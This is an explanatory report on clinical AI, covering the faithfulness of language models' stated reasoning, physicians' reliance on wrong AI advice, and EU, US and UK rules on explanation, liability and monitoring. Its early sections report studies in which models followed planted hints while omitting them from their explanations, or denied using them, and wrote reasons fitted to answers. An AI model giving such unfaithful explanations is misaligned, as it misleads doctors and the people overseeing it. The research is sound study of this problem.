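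### Reasons composed to fit an answer

A language model writes its text in small pieces, each of which depends on the question and everything written so far. Its written reasoning can therefore affect the answer only if it comes before the answer. Even then it may have no effect, because the model processes the whole question before it writes its first word, and that computation may favour one diagnosis so strongly that any written steps will lead to it.

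The reasons may even come from a different system than the one that made the diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network classified photographs of skin, and GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI, then explained the result. The network mistook one unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited, among other things, a mismatch between the two halves of the mole. A dermatologist could check whether the mole was lopsided, but she would learn nothing about how the network had reached its diagnosis, because GPT-4V had written the reasons to fit that diagnosis.

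The same model usually writes both the answer and the reasons, and the text alone doesn't show whether the reasons produced the answer. To find out, researchers have to change part of the input and compare the model's new response with the original.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. As *Lie to Me* (2026) describes it, they added irrelevant cues to questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues swayed the models' answers but never appeared in the stated reasoning.

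Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added hints such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", some of which were wrong. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, so a doctor reading them would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

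The hint was crude, and it is not surprising that the models followed it, since developers train them to follow instructions. But something similar can easily happen in a clinic. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" has also given the model a hint, and it may agree and give reasons for her opinion. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models produced false medical information to comply with plainly illogical requests. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

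*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a doctor might think of lupus because a colleague mentioned it, then find the typical rash and antibodies, and write only about those. Her note would be incomplete, but the rash and antibodies would still be among her reasons. The objection is fair for hints that nudge a model towards an answer it already had grounds for. It is weaker for Afolabi and colleagues' wrong hints, because those usually reversed the answer, so an explanation that omits them leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

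### Taking away the evidence

Another test removes the evidence that a model cites and checks whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, give an example with GPT-4o-mini:

1. The model reads about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large blood vessel in the wrong position over the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium during the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further examination would most likely show.
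2. The model answers that the baby will have too little parathyroid hormone. It lists five reasons: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder that can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands) and underactive parathyroid glands.
3. The researchers delete the jaw and the palate from the case and ask again. The answer stays the same, so they count the facial features as a reason that the model cited but did not use.
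4. They restore those details and delete the abnormal blood vessel. The answer changes to an X-ray sign of a blocked bowel, so they count the heart defect as a real cause.
5. They do the same with the other three reasons. In total, three of the five change the answer, which gives a score of 60%.

Across six models and 150 questions, only 23.3% of the cited reasons changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on three commercial models and found that only about 10% of the stated steps changed the answer.

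The other reasons may still have been relevant despite these low figures, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A surgeon who diagnoses appendicitis from pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and a raised white cell count would make the same diagnosis without the fever, but the fever is still a real reason for it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time cannot detect reasons that work together, and describe their results as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof.

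The test can also count too many reasons as real. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited reason changed the answer more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They suggest that models find correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that when a model has low confidence in its answer, almost any change to the question can change that answer, so whatever the researchers delete looks like a cause. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about the newborn when they only reworded the case.

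Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered details instead of removing them. They changed patients' ages or sexes, negated findings and reversed the severity of illnesses. In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness". The model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Among the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. The rate for individual models ranged from 26% to 96%.

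Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. An explanation can also reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference, such as the sex of a patient with a broken wrist. But an explanation that discusses an acute illness when the question is about a chronic one does not describe the patient. Xu, Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written reasoning or asked for an answer without any reasoning, so the models often did not need the steps they wrote.

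Most of those 11 models were small, and all the models in these studies are older than the best ones doctors can use now. Newer models may not reduce the problem, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The hint test gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers know which hint they added and can see the answers move towards it. The test shows that doctors cannot count on a language model to reveal a bad reason. None of these tests shows that stated reasoning is always unfaithful. They use multiple-choice questions, whereas a doctor on a ward usually gives the model a long, untidy history.

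### What happens when the advice is wrong?

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained in AI would follow a model's bad advice when they were free to ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about each. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower.

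The course covered how to evaluate a model's output, according to the registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). It did not fully protect the physicians, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference in scores may come from good advice helping doctors rather than from errors pulling them below what they would score unaided. The benefit of good advice can be large. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial from the same research group in which 58 physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources.

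In the successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 about six cases, and the researchers planted errors in three of them. Half the trial tested a warning system that told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests and showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings contained no medical argument, which suggests that doctors can benefit from knowing that an answer is doubtful without being told why. However, other models may easily detect a planted error but share a mistake that they all learned from the same medical texts.

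*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes instead. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right with each kind of advice and how often the radiologists followed it. It gives ranges because the researchers separated sound explanations from flawed ones.

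| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4 correct | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points ahead of those working alone and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them notice errors, but it did so only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. These figures rest on only four or five cases.

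Part of the 7.2-point gain probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. Among cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the benefit was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning may have some effect of its own.

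The result for the ranked list is surprising, because alternatives ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Designers therefore can't assume that giving doctors more options will make them more critical.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They first worked alone, then saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally read its reasoning. The list improved their scores, mainly among those with less experience of blood diseases. Reading the reasoning did not significantly improve them further. It also did not help physicians when the list omitted the correct diagnosis, because the reasoning supported the diagnoses on the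 list.

### Does experience protect doctors?

Xu, Hu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. It included 623 laypeople, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its diagnosis raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on its own and by 13.4 points with GPT-4V's explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one. Laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

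The study also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, identifying a disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it. The lead author thinks experts test an explanation against what they know, while people with less experience can treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice cannot lower the accuracy of a doctor who would have been wrong anyway. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. More of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that experience does help.

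One benefit of the explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with GPT-4V's reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). This is useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. GPT-4V had written its reasons to fit another system's diagnosis, so the result also shows that an explanation can help a doctor without being faithful to how the diagnosis was reached.

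When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, more of them were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 points, with GPT-4V's explanations. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by whether they saw the AI's diagnosis before or after forming their own. Even so, a doctor who has already written down her own diagnosis can compare it with the model's argument.

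### What can a doctor check?

The best argument for stated reasoning is that a doctor can check it even if it is unfaithful. If a model writes that a patient's potassium is 5.9, she can look at the laboratory report. If it cites a guideline, she can read the passage, and if it concludes that the patient needs dialysis, she can judge whether that follows. A heat map contains no claims she could check this way.

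For calculations, developers can have the model write out steps that produce the answer. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which then calculates the answer. A pharmacist checking a drug dose, for example, could read the formula and know that it produced the number. The formula could still be wrong for that patient, and few diagnoses can be reduced to a formula.

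Checking the sources a language model cites can be difficult. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them with its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

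CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating its citations found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
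| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Most physicians gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary citation quality. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, these physicians had the relevant sentences highlighted and had to judge every source, which is more checking than a busy clinic is likely to allow.

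Omissions in a model's explanation are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a language model attributes a young woman's chest pain to a strained muscle because the pain gets worse when she moves, her ECG is normal and she went rowing the day before. All of this is true, and the conclusion is reasonable. But the explanation leaves out that she takes the contraceptive pill and has a swollen calf, which together suggest a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who checks only the stated reasons will find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the doctor has to go back to the patient and consider what else could explain the pain.

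### Which kind of reasons does safety need?

For a decision about one patient, a doctor gains more from checking the argument for a diagnosis than from a faithful account of how the model worked. Checking the argument shows her whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, while a faithful account would show what produced it, which may be quite different. In the earlier example of a suspected tear in the aorta, the patient's signs justify a scan whatever happened inside the model. A faithful account of a bad diagnosis protects the patient only if someone recognises the fault in it.

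A faithful explanation would still help the doctor in some cases. If the model wrote that it had chosen pneumonia because she suggested it, she would know not to count its answer as a second opinion. Since she cannot rely on getting that warning, she would do better to describe the patient without naming the disease she suspects.

Developers and regulators have more need to know how a model works, because they have to predict how it will behave in cases no doctor has checked yet. But they should not treat its stated reasons as evidence of how it works. To find out whether a model treats men and women differently, they can change the patient's sex and compare the results. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1 by changing only the pronouns in medical cases. The reasoning was very similar overall, but the model sometimes cited different risk factors and guidelines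 even when the diagnosis stayed the same, which no one could have noticed from a single explanation.

A checkable argument protects patients only if the doctor has the knowledge and time to check it. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times as long as its shortest kind of advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A hospital may have to choose between saving time with a language model and relying on its doctors to check every answer.

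## Does any law require an explanation?

No general rule in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom entitles patients to know why a clinical AI system produced a particular output. EU law comes closest, with two rights to an explanation, but one excludes most diagnostic software and the other covers only decisions that a machine in effect makes by itself. Most other rules concern information about the system as a whole, and usually entitle clinicians or hospitals, rather than patients, to receive it.

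### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public health care or sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under other EU laws. Most software for diagnosis and treatment qualifies in this second way, as a medical device.

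Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any features that help to explain an output. The Act does not specify how much a hospital has to understand to "interpret" an output. A regulator might accept that a radiologist can interpret Transpara's "elevated" category if they know how often it turns out to mean cancer, even if they don't know what raised the score.

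Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help them interpret the output. A hospital that relied on heat maps alone would have little evidence that they were enough, since clinicians who saw them in experiments still followed a lot of wrong advice.

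Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to the person affected. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, anyone it significantly affects in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A woman could use it if a public authority refused her treatment after an AI system assessed her eligibility, but not if a mammography program missed her cancer, although the missed cancer may have harmed her more. Even the woman refused treatment might learn only what part the system played and which criteria counted, not how the model produced its output.

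Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The amending regulation that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices.

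It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. However, the delay covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a hospital could answer a request today by arguing that no system is legally high-risk yet.

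Medical device makers may eventually be exempted from some of these duties. The European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where the law on a type of product already contains similar AI rules, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. The Medical Device Regulation currently requires clinical evidence and instructions for use, but not reasons for individual outputs.

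### What counts as "meaningful information"?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an older right. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase meant, until the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

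A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed much more information, including the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the formula and values.

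The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system did not remove the duty to explain. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

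A hospital could meet this standard with a black box. Suppose a program gave a man low priority for a kidney transplant. Staff could change his recorded heart function to normal, run the program again, and tell him that he would then have been in the top group. The words "actually applied" restrict the explanation more than the choice of model. In effect, the Court requires an explanation to be faithful to what produced the result, so a heat map or a language model's paragraph that was not faithful should fail, however convincing it was.

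This is the strongest legal right to the reasoning behind one output, but few patients can use it. A doctor who weighs a sepsis score against her own examination makes the decision herself, so it is not solely automated. The right may still apply when staff follow a score almost automatically. In the earlier SCHUFA case, also about credit, the Court treated a score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A patient could argue that the same applies to a triage score that nurses hardly ever overrule. The argument is reasonable, but both rulings concerned contracts, and a court might treat a nurse's professional judgement differently.

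Under the GDPR, a hospital that let a program decide alone based on health data would also need either the patient's explicit consent or a law permitting such decisions for reasons of substantial public interest.

### How explanation became a boundary in American law

In the United States, the possibility of checking a program's reasons helps to determine whether the FDA regulates it at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

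1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

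A program that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but the FDA oversees it as a device. Congress therefore treated a doctor's ability to check the software as a substitute for the regulator's scrutiny, which is risky because a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation may not do so. The WHO's non-binding advice instead puts evidence first, whether or not anyone can explain the system.

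Some systems are devices whether or not they explain their output. Transpara fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it would be a device even if radiologists could follow every step. The FDA's current guidance on the four criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), also classes software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, because staff have to act too quickly to review the reasons for an alert.

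For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that it helps if clinicians can see how the software's logic applied to that patient. Developers may use other methods, provided clinicians can review the basis of the software's recommendation.

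One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its advice. It fails the FDA's test because doctors cannot tell exactly which information it takes from the record, do not get enough detail about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their patients, and do not know the key variables behind the recommendation. The first two problems concern transparency. A feature attribution might fix the third, but the FDA does not discuss whether an approximate one would be good enough.

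### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a disease counted as a device. The FDA still interprets the statute in much the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can now avoid device regulation, but a program that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot.

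*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), describes the old disclosure requirements as almost impossible to meet. The new guidance lets developers summarise their general approach and put the most useful details first, to avoid overloading doctors. That fits the evidence that long explanations take time and do not reliably help. But Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them, and a shorter summary does not reduce that danger.

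The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the move doesn't change how the FDA treats such software, and that the agency has not defined "time-critical".

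The guidance mentions AI only as one example of a method, and it does not settle whether a chatbot for doctors can meet the fourth criterion. A doctor could review the reasoning a chatbot gives, but that reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. The case would be stronger for a tool that quotes a current guideline and shows how the patient meets that guideline's criteria. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper sets no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but the agency plans to follow it with formal guidance.

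### The end of a transparency rule for health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, has covered decision support in electronic health records. Developers of certified record systems had to provide "source attributes" by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded a tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to make this information available to clinicians in plain language. It described the tool in general and did not explain a particular patient's result.

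The government has repealed these requirements, but they remain in force until 28 December 2026. The new rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes every source attribute and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, and 99% of hospitals reported having one in 2024.

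The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which runs the programme, cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. But hospitals also need the information to choose a tool, even if doctors may well have made little use of it during consultations. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI without standard disclosures. A hospital can still demand the information in its contracts, though a small one may have little bargaining power. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

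Under the two American changes, a risk score can now reach doctors without the FDA's review, and from 28 December its supplier will no longer have to describe the training data to keep a record system certified. The fourth criterion still applies to such a score, but the developer is the first to judge whether the score meets it.

### Candour and consent in the United Kingdom

The UK has no specific legal duty to explain a clinical AI output. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with digital systems, and the moral argument from responsibility starts from the same premise. Device regulators concentrate on performance. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that official evaluations focus much less on whether staff can explain a single result or investigate it after a patient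 is harmed.

In the paper's invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused. A triage program rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and within hours she is in septic shock. Investigators find that her beta-blockers had slowed her heart, hiding the fast pulse that the program weighted heavily. They cannot find out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

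In England, Regulation 20, the duty of candour, requires health-care organisations to tell a patient what happened after a serious safety incident, apologise, and give a true account of all the facts they know. The paper argues that a black box can undermine this duty. The argument is persuasive ethically but overstates the law, because an organisation does not have to report facts it does not know. The hospital could comply by telling the woman about the low score, the delay and the beta-blockers, and admitting that it could not explain the rest. It could also rerun the program with a faster pulse and tell her whether the score changed.

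In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the leading case on what doctors must tell patients before treatment, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. The case did not involve AI. An AI program's high error rate in patients like the one being treated would be easier to describe as a material risk than the fact that nobody can follow the program's calculations.

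In June 2024, the UK's device regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic "when available". They are voluntary, and the qualifier "when available" allows for black-box devices.

| Rule | Who can benefit | What it demands | Status in early December 2026 |
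|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and other users | General information and an output they can interpret | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who supervise the system | The means to oversee it | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions using Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of one decision | Start date unclear |
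| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to solely automated decisions | The reasoning behind one result | In force |
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | Clinicians | General information and a reviewable basis for each recommendation | In force, as a condition for avoiding device regulation |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Clinicians using certified records | General information | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| Duty of candour (England) | Patients after a serious incident | The known facts about one incident | In force |
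| *Montgomery* | Patients choosing treatment | Material risks and alternatives | In force |
| Joint principles of 2024 | Clinicians, patients and others | General information, and logic when available | Voluntary |

### Who is liable when the system is wrong?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused the harm. Neither following a program's recommendation nor overruling it settles whether the doctor was negligent. Suppose a program recommends three times the normal dose of a drug. If the doctor gives that dose and it harms the patient, she will have to justify departing from normal practice, and she cannot cite the program's reasons if nobody knows them. If she gives the normal dose and the patient dies, she will probably not be liable, even if the higher dose would have saved him.

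The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out this imbalance in 2019. It encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes a system that outperforms them. The legal standard could also shift towards following the program. If most hospitals adopted software that found more cancers than radiologists did, a radiologist who dismissed its warning without checking might fall below the standard of care. In either situation, she would be legally safer if she had recorded her reasons.

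No court appears to have decided whether a clinician was negligent in following or overruling a black box. The closest cases involve ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery when staff did not monitor his oxygen continuously, although his surgeon had meant to order continuous monitoring. His family blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software, and an American appeals court revived their claim against its maker. Lawyers in such a case can show a jury how the software turned the surgeon's choices into an order. With a black box, it may be hard to tell whether the software was defective or the doctor used it badly, and the maker and the doctor can each blame the other.

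The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the patient to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that the defect is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The directive does not require systems to be explainable, but a manufacturer that cannot explain what its software did will find it harder to defend itself.

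## What else could protect patients when the reasoning stays hidden?

Liability law compensates patients after a system has harmed them. To prevent harm, hospitals and regulators can test a system, restrict what it does, monitor its results and change how staff work with it. They can do this without knowing how the system reached any particular output.

### What a clinician can do with two numbers

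Suppose a hospital has a black-box sepsis alert that goes off for 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients on each of two wards.

| | Ward where 5% have sepsis | Ward where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
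| Share of alerts that are true | 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30% | 16 ÷ 114 ≈ 14% |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |

The software is the same on both wards, but an alert on the first is twice as likely to be correct. A nurse who knows the 30% figure can see that an alert is a good reason to examine the patient and repeat the lactate test, though most patients with an alert do not have sepsis. She also knows that the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis, because the system misses one case in five.

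A doctor can combine the alert with her own opinion. Alerts are eight times as common among patients with sepsis as among the others (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight:

odds after the alert = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If she had put a patient's chance of sepsis at 20%, the odds were 1 to 4. The alert raises them to 8 to 4, a chance of 67%. For a patient she had put at 1%, the alert raises the chance to only about 7.5%.

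This works only if the alert adds something she had not already considered. If she chose 20% because of a fever, and the same fever set off the alert, she has counted it twice. A list of the inputs behind the alert would help her notice the overlap, so explanations have a modest use even here.

### Testing elsewhere, then at home

The calculation is reliable only if its two figures are accurate, and a vendor's figures may not hold in another hospital. Epic, an American health records company, supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in 2021, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* cites the Epic model in support of interpretability and attributes its failures partly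 to a lack of transparency towards users. But the Michigan researchers found the problem by comparing alerts with diagnoses, which they could have done with any black box.

External validation identifies a model that does not work on new patients. It can't show whether an accurate model helps anyone, because staff may ignore the alerts or already have the information. A randomised trial can, although it is slow and usually includes few patients with rare conditions.

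A hospital can also run a new system silently for a few months, hiding its outputs from staff and comparing them with what happens to patients. This catches problems caused by local differences in equipment or coding habits. Many hospitals skip this kind of check. In a survey published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

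Small hospitals also have too few patients for a silent test to measure an alert's accuracy precisely. If a test includes 40 patients with sepsis and the alert catches 32 of them, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 91%. Subgroups such as children or transplant patients would be smaller still. Hospitals could pool their results if they use the same version of the software.

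### Following the results

A system that passes its tests can still get worse when the patients, the equipment or the software changes. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed its patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. Staff noticed because the number of alerts jumped. A gradual rise in missed cases is harder to notice because missed cases don't trigger an alert.

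Successful treatment can also distort the results. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. If a hospital retrained the model on such records, the model could stop flagging similar patients. To avoid this, staff would have to review a sample of cases by hand.

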